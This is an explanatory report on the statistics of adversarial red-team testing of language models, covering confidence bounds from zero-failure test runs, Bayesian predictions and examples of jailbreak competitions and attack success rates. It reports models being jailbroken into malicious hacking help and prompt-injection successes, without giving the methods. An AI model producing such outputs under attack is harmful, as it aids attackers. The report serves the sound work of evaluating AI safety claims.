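# What a passing adversarial test suite can and cannot certify about deployed AI safety

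## What a passing result is taken to show

An adversarial test suite is a finite set of inputs meant to make an AI system misbehave, or a procedure for producing such inputs. Companies that build chatbots and other systems on large language models run these suites before a release, and often again afterwards. They want to learn whether an attacker can get the system to do what it should refuse, such as write malware or hand over private data. People in the field call this work red-teaming and call a way past a system's protections a jailbreak. A clean result is a run of the full suite in which no attack succeeds. Developers cite clean results when they release a model, and Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

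### How one trial runs

Testers count each trial as one test. In the simplest case, a tester sends one prompt, the system returns one response, and a judge decides whether the response is a failure, meaning that it is harmful under the test's written criterion. The judge can be a person, a program that applies fixed rules, or another language model.

Large suites automate every step. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested two Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories of harm. A toolkit called HackAgent used an attacker model against each target model and scored the responses. Three judge models then voted on every apparently successful attack, according to the lab's page on the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026). Such a review can remove false positives, but it can't recover successful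 attacks that the first scoring missed.

A trial can also be much larger than a prompt. It can be a whole conversation or a campaign, which is one complete run of an attacker who adapts along the way. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run only one trial. Kaur insists that testers state which kind of trial they mean.

The number of failures a test finds depends heavily on how the criterion for failure is written. The testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and reported 11 candidate breaks. In its *System Card* (2026), a report developers publish alongside a release, Anthropic judged that all 11 stayed within what its policy allows and that Fable 5.1 alone never produced a working end-to-end exploit. But four of the sessions did end in a working exploit, with help from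 a less capable model. The test therefore found no failures if the criterion covers only what Fable 5.1 produced by itself, but four if it covers what the attacker had at the end.

Attackers and developers also disagree publicly about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covered a hacker who claimed to have broken the earlier Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic's reply that this was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since published a list that sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from prohibited to benign, and excludes some well-known tricks, such as getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it).

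Results that include failures are usually given as an attack success rate, the share of attacks, or of attacked requests, that produce a failure within a stated number of attempts. The same run can yield very different rates depending on which is counted. In a test of Fable 5.1 as a coding assistant, an automated attacker got 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports that, without one optional safeguard, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and that at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that jailbreak success also varies with the attacker's assumed access, the number of attempts allowed, the judge and the defences switched on. Companies choose these differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

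### How developers cite a clean result

Anthropic released Fable 5, for example, in June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous help with hacking or biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two competitions that rewarded people for breaking the hacking safeguards. The private one drew 2,000 submissions against Fable 5, and none succeeded. The public one ran against an older model with similar safeguards and drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks most or all of the forbidden tasks at once. Two attempts did succeed on single tasks, so whether the public competition produced a clean result depends, again, on whether the criterion is no universal jailbreak or no success at all.

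Press reports repeated the figures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* cited the 1,000 hours alongside the company's statement that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". SC Media reported that an outside tester had tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques and that Fable 5 had not complied with any single-turn request for help with cyberattacks.

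Not every developer reports zero successful attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures let readers compare the model with an older one, and they make clear that some attacks work.

From here on, this report uses a simpler example, in which a chatbot gives one response to each of 3,000 attack prompts and never fails. Its developer then releases it, and it receives 10 million comparable requests a day. Every 26 seconds, it handles as many requests as the whole test contained.

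### Three claims behind "it passed"

The developer of this chatbot might mean that failures are rare. In full, the claim is that a trial drawn at random from a stated distribution of inputs has a small probability of failure, called the failure rate *p*. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives an example of a complete claim of this kind. A company would accept one version of a customer-support bot, for billing disputes among a described population of customers, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a serious failure in one conversation was below a hypothetical threshold of 2.5%. The example specifies the users, the trial, the failure, the version and the required confidence. Published results seldom specify all of these. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one result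 that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harmful outcomes.

The developer might instead mean that no working attack exists. This is a far stronger claim because it covers every input anyone could send, and a single counterexample refutes it. Anthropic doesn't claim this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible for any AI model. The company made the narrower claim that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June.

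Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1. It responded that much weaker models could find the same software flaws and that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work. By that account, the technique was not a universal jailbreak, so the claim that none had been found still held, but it did disprove the broader claim that no working attack exists.

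The remaining possibility is that a passing result shows how hard an attack is to find: one may exist, but finding it takes at least a stated amount of effort. Anthropic, for example, expected Fable 5's hacking safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. The same system card includes findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Its red-teamers needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew answers to single hacking questions. After about two more days, they got the model to do some multi-step malicious work, but not to complete long tasks reliably. These findings don't necessarily refute Anthropic's claim, because whether the safeguards lasted hours or days depends on which of these outcomes counts as the failure. The institute also warned against reading its times as a measure of relative robustness.

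One of these claims can be true while another is false. Suppose exactly one odd string of text unlocks the chatbot, and no ordinary user would ever type it. Ordinary users would then almost never see a failure, but the claim that no attack exists would be false. Finding the string might take an afternoon or a year, but once someone posts it online, the attack takes almost no effort.

### Finding faults and estimating how often they strike

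Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, and they distinguish failures from faults. *Software Reliability Theory* defines a failure as the moment when a user perceives that a program has stopped delivering the expected service. A fault is the defect in the program that causes the failure. A fault may cause failures daily or cause none for centuries.

Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing by purpose. Debug testing looks for faults to repair, so the tester deliberately picks hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing checks whether the evidence supports a stated limit on how often the system will fail in service, so the cases have to resemble real use. Zhao compares the two to learning to drive, where an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres during practice, while an examiner follows a protocol that aims to resemble ordinary driving.

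The number of faults repaired may be a poor guide to the failure rate. In a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, Adams found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 1/5, or 0.2. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair at IBM came from fixing a small number of faults that caused frequent failures and turned up early in a program's life.

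Adversarial suites are mostly debug testing, since testers choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. A clean result on 3,000 such prompts may well be more impressive than one on 3,000 ordinary questions, but it doesn't estimate how often the chatbot will fail in use unless someone can connect the chosen prompts to the requests that will arrive. Zhao notes one legitimate way to do this, which is to oversample the dangerous cases and then reweight the outcomes. This requires knowing how often each kind of case occurs in operation.

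Adams's lesson only partly applies to attacks. IBM's customers ran into faults by accident, so fixing a 5,000-year fault could reasonably wait. An attacker searches for such faults and can trigger one repeatedly after finding it. Zhao limits the argument to reliability and leaves security to a separate threat analysis. The chatbot's developer needs both analyses, because the 10 million daily requests will come from people with all sorts of intentions.

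### The inference as six premises

To get from "no failures in 3,000 prompts" to "safe in deployment", the developer has to assume several things, usually without writing them down:

1. The test had enough trials.
2. The trials were independent.
3. The judge saw every failure.
4. Deployment gives attackers no more attempts than the test did.
5. Attackers in deployment are no better than the attackers in the test.
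6. The deployed system and its use match the test.

Kaur uses a shorter list of three conditions: enough statistical power, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. The longer list of six includes the judge and the number of attempts separately, because a problem with either can spoil an otherwise sound result. If one of the six conditions is not met, the chatbot may still be safe, but the clean result no longer gives the support the developer wanted.

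"Enough" in the first premise has no meaning until someone specifies an acceptable failure rate. At the chatbot's ten million requests a day, one failure in a million is ten failures a day, and one in a thousand is 10,000. The premise is that 3,000 trials are enough to distinguish an acceptable rate from an unacceptable one. By themselves, 3,000 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

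The second premise is that the 3,000 prompts were independent trials, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities of the others. If the testers wrote 30 templates and made 100 variants of each, a refusal of one variant probably makes refusals of the other 99 more likely, and the suite then provides less evidence than 3,000 independent prompts would.

Zhao points out that an actual failure is distinct from the judgement about it, and calls the judge an "oracle", as engineers do. A judge can pass a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. Only the first mistake matters for a clean result, and the third premise is that the judge never made it, so zero recorded failures means zero actual failures.

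The fourth premise concerns how often one attacker may try for the same goal, not total traffic. The chatbot's testers sent each prompt once, but a user who meets a refusal can try again. Retries raised the success rate on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Anthropic reports an attack success rate for Fable 5.1 of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen.

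In the fifth premise, "no better" means no more skilled, no better equipped and no more persistent. The premise also covers attackers who adapt to the system's answers. Testers can face restrictions, as they did in the Fable 5 competitions. Participants had no access to the model's programming interface (API), which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists both restrictions as limits on its confidence in the results.

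In the sixth premise, the "system" includes the model, the system prompt, the filters and whatever routes requests from one model to another. With the same weights (the numbers that training produces), Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful single-turn requests through the bare programming interface and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt was in place. Its failure rate was therefore about eleven times as high through the interface, at 5.33% against 0.47%. "Use" means the mix of requests and conditions that the system meets, which engineers call its operational profile. The running example assumes much of this premise by describing the 10 million requests as "comparable", but a real developer would have to show that they are.

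The claims described earlier depend on these premises to different degrees. The claim that failures are rare relies most on the number and independence of the trials, the accuracy of the judge, and how closely the tests match deployment. A claim about the resources an attacker needs depends most on the attempts made and the skill of the testers. The claim that no working attack exists does not follow even if all six premises hold, because 3,000 independent and perfectly judged trials are still only a sample of what people could send.

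## The upper bound that zero failures gives

Suppose for now that every premise after the first holds: the chatbot's 3,000 trials are independent, the judge makes no mistakes, and the test prompts are a fair sample of future requests. A chatbot that occasionally fails could still pass all 3,000 trials by luck, and the lower its failure rate, the more likely this is.

### Deriving the bound

If a trial fails with probability *p*, it passes with probability 1 − *p*. The probabilities of independent trials multiply, so the chance that all *n* trials pass is

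(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A chatbot that fails once in 100 requests has less than one chance in a trillion of passing all 3,000 trials. At one failure in 1,000 requests the chance is about 5%, and at one in 10,000 it is 74%. Passing every trial is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 100, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000.

To get a bound, the developer has to decide how improbable a clean result must be under a given rate before ruling that rate out. The usual cutoff is 5%. Setting the chance of a clean result equal to 0.05 and taking the *n*th root gives the bound:

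(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With *n* = 3,000, *p* is 0.000998, or about one in 1,002. Any chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

There is a shortcut that needs no calculator. Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

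*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule works well even for small samples. With 20 trials, it gives an upper bound of 15% and the exact formula gives 14%, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) note in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

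Eypasch and his co-authors were writing for surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across the series. Given these figures, they thought it premature or even irresponsible to call a technique "the method of choice" because of a single study.

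The surgeons with the bound of 12 in 100 had reported fewer operations than the others, but weren't necessarily more dangerous. Similarly, a developer who runs 300 trials without a failure gets a bound ten times as high as one who runs 3,000, but may still have the safer chatbot.

The bound isn't a best guess at the failure rate either. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, which is twelve times the known risk of the old one. But a dye exactly as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the trial hardly helps a doctor choose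 between them. Winkler and his co-authors get a more useful estimate with Bayesian methods, which also use what doctors knew beforehand.

### The exact interval behind the rule

The formula for zero failures is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934 and handles any number of failures. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a test would produce the observed number of failures or fewer 5% of the time. With zero failures, there can't be fewer, so the definition reduces to the equation above.

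When a test does find failures, the method also gives a lower limit. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for instance, reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate per prompt.

That interval is two-sided, so it splits the 5% chance of error equally between its two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which for zero failures at 95% confidence gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). For the chatbot this is one in 814, compared with one in 1,002 for the one-sided version. The lower limit after a clean result is always zero, so a developer who only wants a ceiling has little reason to assign half of the permitted error to it. Published bounds can differ by about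 a fifth for this reason alone, so a careful report states which version it uses.

The confidence interval formula in most introductory textbooks fails badly when a test finds no failures. It takes the observed failure rate *r* and adds and subtracts a margin proportional to √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of trials. With no failures, *r* is zero and so is the margin, whether the test had three trials or 3,000. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that, for any fixed number of trials, the chance that this interval contains the true rate falls towards zero as the true rate does.

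They also criticize the Clopper-Pearson interval as "wastefully conservative", because it contains the true rate at least as often as it should and in many cases much more often. But the Jeffreys interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, has an upper limit that is too low when there are no failures, so they replace that limit with the two-sided Clopper-Pearson value. The disagreement among statisticians about intervals therefore makes little practical difference when a test finds no failures.

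### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes how the method performs over many tests. Suppose a laboratory runs 3,000 trials on each system it receives and announces that the failure rate is below one in 1,002 whenever no trial fails. If a system's true rate is at or above that level, there is at most a 5% chance that it will pass every trial and the laboratory will make a false announcement.

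Before a test is run, the method has a known chance of producing a correct bound. Once the data are in, the chatbot's failure rate is either below the bound or it isn't, and the theory of confidence intervals gives no probability for either. Concluding that a chatbot with a clean result has a 95% chance of being below the bound is a mistake that *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and traces to confusing what is known before the data arrive with what is known afterwards.

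In an extreme case, the laboratory tests 1,000 chatbots that all have a true failure rate of exactly one in 1,000 requests. About 50 pass, and the laboratory announces that each of these has a failure rate below one in 1,002. All 50 announcements are false, but the method has stayed within its stated error rate because it gave a false bound for only about 5% of the chatbots tested. If all 1,000 chatbots had a failure rate of one in 100,000 instead, about 970 would pass and every announcement would be true.

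So the share of passing chatbots whose true failure rate is below the bound depends on how good the chatbots were to begin with, which the test result doesn't show. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, explains that assigning a probability to one particular interval requires a further assumption, called a prior distribution, about which values were plausible before the test. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found such misunderstandings in every population that researchers had investigated, including people with long experience and substantial education.

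Even a true bound shows that a chatbot is safe only if the bound is below the acceptable failure rate.

The 95% also assumes that nobody chose the result because it had no failures. The guide lists this assumption for P values, which are closely related, and it applies to the bound too. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing a suite of 3,000 prompts. If its developer runs 20 suites of that size, with fresh prompts each time, there is a 64% chance that the chatbot passes at least one. A reader who sees only that suite would calculate the usual bound and be wrong.

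### How many trials a target rate needs

A developer can also start from the failure rate that the test is supposed to rule out and work back to the number of trials:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

Kaur uses this formula to calculate that ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 clean trials. Ruling out one in 1,000 takes 2,995, one in 10,000 takes 29,956, and one in 100,000 takes 299,572. Each tenfold reduction in the rate needs about ten times as many trials, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% at a rate of one in 1,000 increases the requirement by only about half, from 2,995 trials to 4,603.

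Most public suites are large enough for the first of these targets but too small for the second. AdvBench, one of the most widely cited, has 520 prompts, so a run with no failures gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. The table below extends Kaur's calculations to a few more suite sizes. Its last four columns give the chance that a system with the stated true failure rate produces no failures, assuming independent trials and a perfect judge.

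| Suite | Trials | 95% upper bound | Passes at 1 in 100 | Passes at 1 in 1,000 | Passes at 1 in 10,000 | Passes at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
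| The example chatbot's suite | 3,000 | 0.10% | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| Ten times that suite | 30,000 | 0.01% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 74.1% |
| A very large suite | 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

The SafetyBench subset consists of multiple-choice questions, so it is included here only as an example of size. Among the other public suites, AdvBench is large enough that a system that fails once in 100 requests has a 99.5% chance of failing it at least once. That is useful for a kind of harm that the developer expects to be common. But a system that fails once in 1,000 requests is more likely than not to pass AdvBench, and one that fails once in 10,000 almost always passes.

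Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more trials than putting an upper bound on one. Suppose an old model fails on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and that using AdvBench gives only a 22.6% chance. A suite can be large enough to show that each model's failure rate is below 1% but far too small to show which model is better. If both models pass without a failure, the results give no reason to rank one above the other.

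A developer can easily publish the bound, since calculating it requires only the number of trials. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) shows how to word it for a different kind of software, a system that uses language models to turn plain English into a formal engineering notation. All 604 test cases ended without errors. The paper reports this as a failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence for cases drawn from the tested mixture of four model backends, and says the bound doesn't extend to arbitrary inputs.

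### From the bound to failures per day

At 10 million comparable requests a day, the example chatbot's bound of 0.0998% allows up to about 9,980 failures a day, or roughly one every nine seconds. The true number may be far lower. A chatbot with 1,000 failures a day would pass the same test 74% of the time, and one with 100 would pass 97% of the time. A clean result therefore barely distinguishes these chatbots from each other or from one that never fails.

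Since the bound is about 3/*n*, passing all *n* trials can't rule out an average of about three failures in the next *n* requests. A test the size of one day's traffic can't rule out an average of about three failures a day. The example chatbot's suite matches only 26 seconds of traffic, so it can't rule out an average of about three failures every 26 seconds. To lower the bound to one expected failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials, which is three full days of traffic.

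The upper bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials run without a failure. Increasing that number from 3,000 to 30,000 lowers the bound from about 10,000 failures a day to about 1,000, and increasing it to 300,000 lowers the bound to about 100. If each trial costs the same, every further tenfold reduction costs about ten times as much as the one before.

A larger suite is also harder to pass. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 74% chance of a clean result on 3,000 trials but only a 5% chance on 30,000. The developer with the larger suite will probably report some failures but may still have better evidence. By the Clopper-Pearson method, one failure in 30,000 trials gives an upper bound of about one in 6,300, much lower than the one in 1,002 from a clean run of 3,000. Judging results by whether any failures were found therefore rewards developers for running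 small tests.

### Why the bound never reaches zero

The upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), stays above zero however large *n* becomes. Any failure rate below the bound would produce a clean result more than 5% of the time, so no number of clean trials can establish that the system never fails.

The problem exists even for a single prompt. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of weighted options, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. The example chatbot answered each test prompt once, so for any one prompt *n* is 1 and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. The 3,000 trials support a claim about the average failure rate over the whole distribution of prompts, but hardly any claim about a particular prompt.

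Nazeri and colleagues illustrate this by sampling many responses from one model to one prompt. They found no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. They argue that the probability of a harmful response is rarely exactly zero, even when training has made it extremely small. Checking every possible response is infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible responses of just 20 tokens.

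Their own method gives a lower bound instead. It steers the search towards harmful responses, rather than sampling at random, and adds up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to those it finds. If the judge is correct, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, which also includes any harmful responses that the search missed. This lower bound holds with certainty, and it rises above zero as soon as the search finds one harmful response that the model could produce. A random sample with no failures, by contrast, always gives a lower bound of zero and an upper bound above zero.

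## How far a clean result should change a belief

After 3,000 clean trials, the chatbot's developer will probably want to know how likely the chatbot is to handle the next 3,000 requests, or the next day's requests, without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate doesn't give that probability, and Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, warn against acting as if it did. They were writing about software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A regulator might require 99% confidence that such software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Using one in 1,000 as the true rate would ignore the other 1%, which covers every rate from one in 1,000 up to failure on every demand, and the bound gives no information about where in that range the rate would lie.

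### Predicting the next trials

Bayesian statistics allows a prediction, but it requires a prior, which gives each possible failure rate a probability before the test. After a clean result, the developer multiplies each probability by the chance that a chatbot with that failure rate would pass, then rescales the results so they add up to one. A rate of one in 100 loses practically all its probability, while a rate of one in 10,000 loses little.

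The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance of passing *k* trials is

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ᵏ d*p* = 1/(*k* + 1)

A chatbot that passes *n* trials and then *m* more has passed *n* + *m* in all. So the chance of *m* further clean trials, given *n* already, is

[1/(*n* + *m* + 1)] / [1/(*n* + 1)] = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

For an observer with no other knowledge, 3,000 clean trials imply a 3,001/6,001 chance, or just over 50%, that the next 3,000 will also be clean. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach the same answer for software that runs continuously. For the same observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

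By the same formula, the next request has a 1 in 3,002 chance of failing. The chance of no failures stays at or above 95% for only the next 157 requests. At 10 million requests a day, the chance of a full day without a failure is 0.03%.

Under the uniform prior, there is also a 95% probability that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright prove that this Bayesian calculation and the ordinary confidence bound always differ by exactly one trial. A developer who accepts the prior may therefore state this probability, which the confidence interval alone doesn't justify.

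### How the answer moves with the prior

The uniform prior is a strange choice for a chatbot because it implies an average failure rate of one half before any testing, and only a 0.1% chance that the rate is below one in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright treat it as one of the Beta distributions, a family with two adjustable numbers. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), and raising its second number has the same effect as adding clean trials that the developer saw earlier. Beta(½, ½), another common prior meant to express ignorance, gives more probability to rates near 0 and near 1 than the uniform prior does.

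The table shows what several priors imply once the chatbot has passed its 3,000 trials.

| Belief before the test | Chance of 3,000 more clean trials | Chance of a clean day (10 million requests) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every rate equally likely | 50.0% | 0.03% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 70.7% | 1.7% |
| Every rate equally likely, updated on 10,000 earlier clean trials | 81.3% | 0.13% |
| 50% chance that it never fails, otherwise every rate equally likely | 99.98% | 99.97% |
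| 50% chance that it never fails, otherwise the least favourable rate | 82.8% | 50.1% |

The two priors meant to express ignorance give different answers, 50% and 71%. The bottom two rows are more troubling, because both start from a 50% chance that the chatbot never fails, yet they give very different odds of a clean day. If a faulty chatbot is equally likely to have any failure rate, most of its possible rates are very high, so a clean test all but rules out a faulty chatbot and leaves the perfect one. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that a prior that looks pessimistic can therefore produce an optimistic conclusion.

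They avoid it by assuming that a faulty system has whichever single failure rate makes the prediction worst. The last row uses the same method. Their example is a safety system in a fleet of cars that has run for a year without failing. If the prior probability that the system has no faults is 50%, the chance of another clean year is above 80% even in the worst case, and a prior of 90% raises that chance to above 95%. As the prediction extends further ahead, the worst case falls towards the prior probability. A day of the chatbot's traffic is over 3,000 times the size of its test, so the test raises the worst-case chance of a clean day only from 50% to 50.1%.

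Nazeri and colleagues argue that a language model's chance of giving a harmful response is rarely exactly zero, so even a modest probability that the model never fails is hard to defend. Strigini and Povyakalo allow a weaker claim instead, that the failure rate is too close to zero to matter in practice. At 10 million requests a day, that rate would have to be far below one in 10 million.

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that, in general, a short test can support a strong claim only if the observer held strong beliefs beforehand. They ask what an observer must already believe to say, after 1,000 clean hours, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that works gives the program a 46% chance before the test begins, and another gives it 49.9%. Similarly, the chatbot's developer could reach even odds of a clean day by using a prior worth about 10 million earlier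 clean trials, but the test would have raised the chance only from 49.99% to 50%.

### Stating only the beliefs one can defend

Few people can honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo note that experts judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An assessor of critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

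In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result from the worst one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to dependent trials and gives an example of such a belief. An assessor might be 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, partly because its developers had to meet a strict standard.

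Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the method in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* to check an informal argument from the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure probability of one in 10,000 for the reactor's protection software. At one stage the argument seemed to be that reasonable confidence in one in 10,000 made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as the true figure.

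Bishop and colleagues suppose that the assessor has a single belief, a probability of 1 − *x* that the failure rate is at most *y*. Before any testing, the worst prior puts the whole of that probability at exactly *y* and puts the remaining doubt, *x*, on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

*x* + *y* − *xy*

The assessor's doubt about the claimed failure rate matters far more than the rate itself. To use one in 1,000 as a safe figure on this basis, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

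Testing helps quickly, because one clean trial rules out a system that always fails. The worst prior now moves the doubt to some lower rate *z*, high enough to do damage but low enough that the system could plausibly have passed. After *n* clean trials, the chance of failure on the next one is

[*y*(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + *z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*] / [(1 − *y*)ⁿ(1 − *x*) + (1 − *z*)ⁿ*x*]

and the assessor uses the *z* that makes this largest. With 99% confidence in a rate of at most one in 2,000, the worst-case chance of failure is 1.05% before testing. It drops to 0.085% after 10 clean trials and to 0.054% after 100. It never drops below 0.05%, however long the test, because the worst prior gives no probability to anything better than one in 2,000.

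Suppose the chatbot's developer can justify being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. In the worst case, the chance of failure on the next request is 10.01% before the test and 0.0113% after 3,000 clean trials. At 10 million requests a day, the expected number of failures falls from about a million to about 1,130. The clean result is strong evidence against a disastrous failure rate, but it does little to improve on the one in 10,000 that the developer already believed in. Further testing cannot bring the worst-case figure below 1,000 a day unless the developer can also justify some confidence that the rate is lower than one in 10,000.

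The worst prior depends on the question being asked. Bishop and colleagues warn that the prior that maximizes the chance of failure on the next demand generally isn't the one that minimizes the chance of surviving a long run of demands. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, finds that when an assessor reuses the worst prior from one question for another, any error makes the result too optimistic. The developer therefore has to redo the calculation to predict a whole day.

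*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case chance that a given number of further demands will be clean when the prior is only partly specified. Its results show how much the details of a prior can matter. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough for a 99% chance that the next 46 will also be clean. If an assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000, and takes the worst case consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's shape within the three ranges, which an assessor would struggle to justify.

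### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

People who disagree about the prior can still agree on how far a result should move them. They need the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds of unsafe after the test = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 0.1 makes the odds that the system is unsafe ten times lower, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

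Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research lab, applies this to AI test suites. The calculation compares two hypotheses. If the system is unsafe, each trial produces a failure with probability *q*₁, and if it is acceptable, with the lower probability *q*₀. A clean result over *n* independent trials has the likelihood ratio

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

For an ordinary set of prompts, Kaur sets *q*₀ at half of *q*₁ because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction.

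If an unsafe system fails on one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on one in 200, the likelihood ratio for a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.073. Someone who began with even odds should then put the probability that the system is unsafe at 6.8%. If the failure rates are instead one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to 43.5%.

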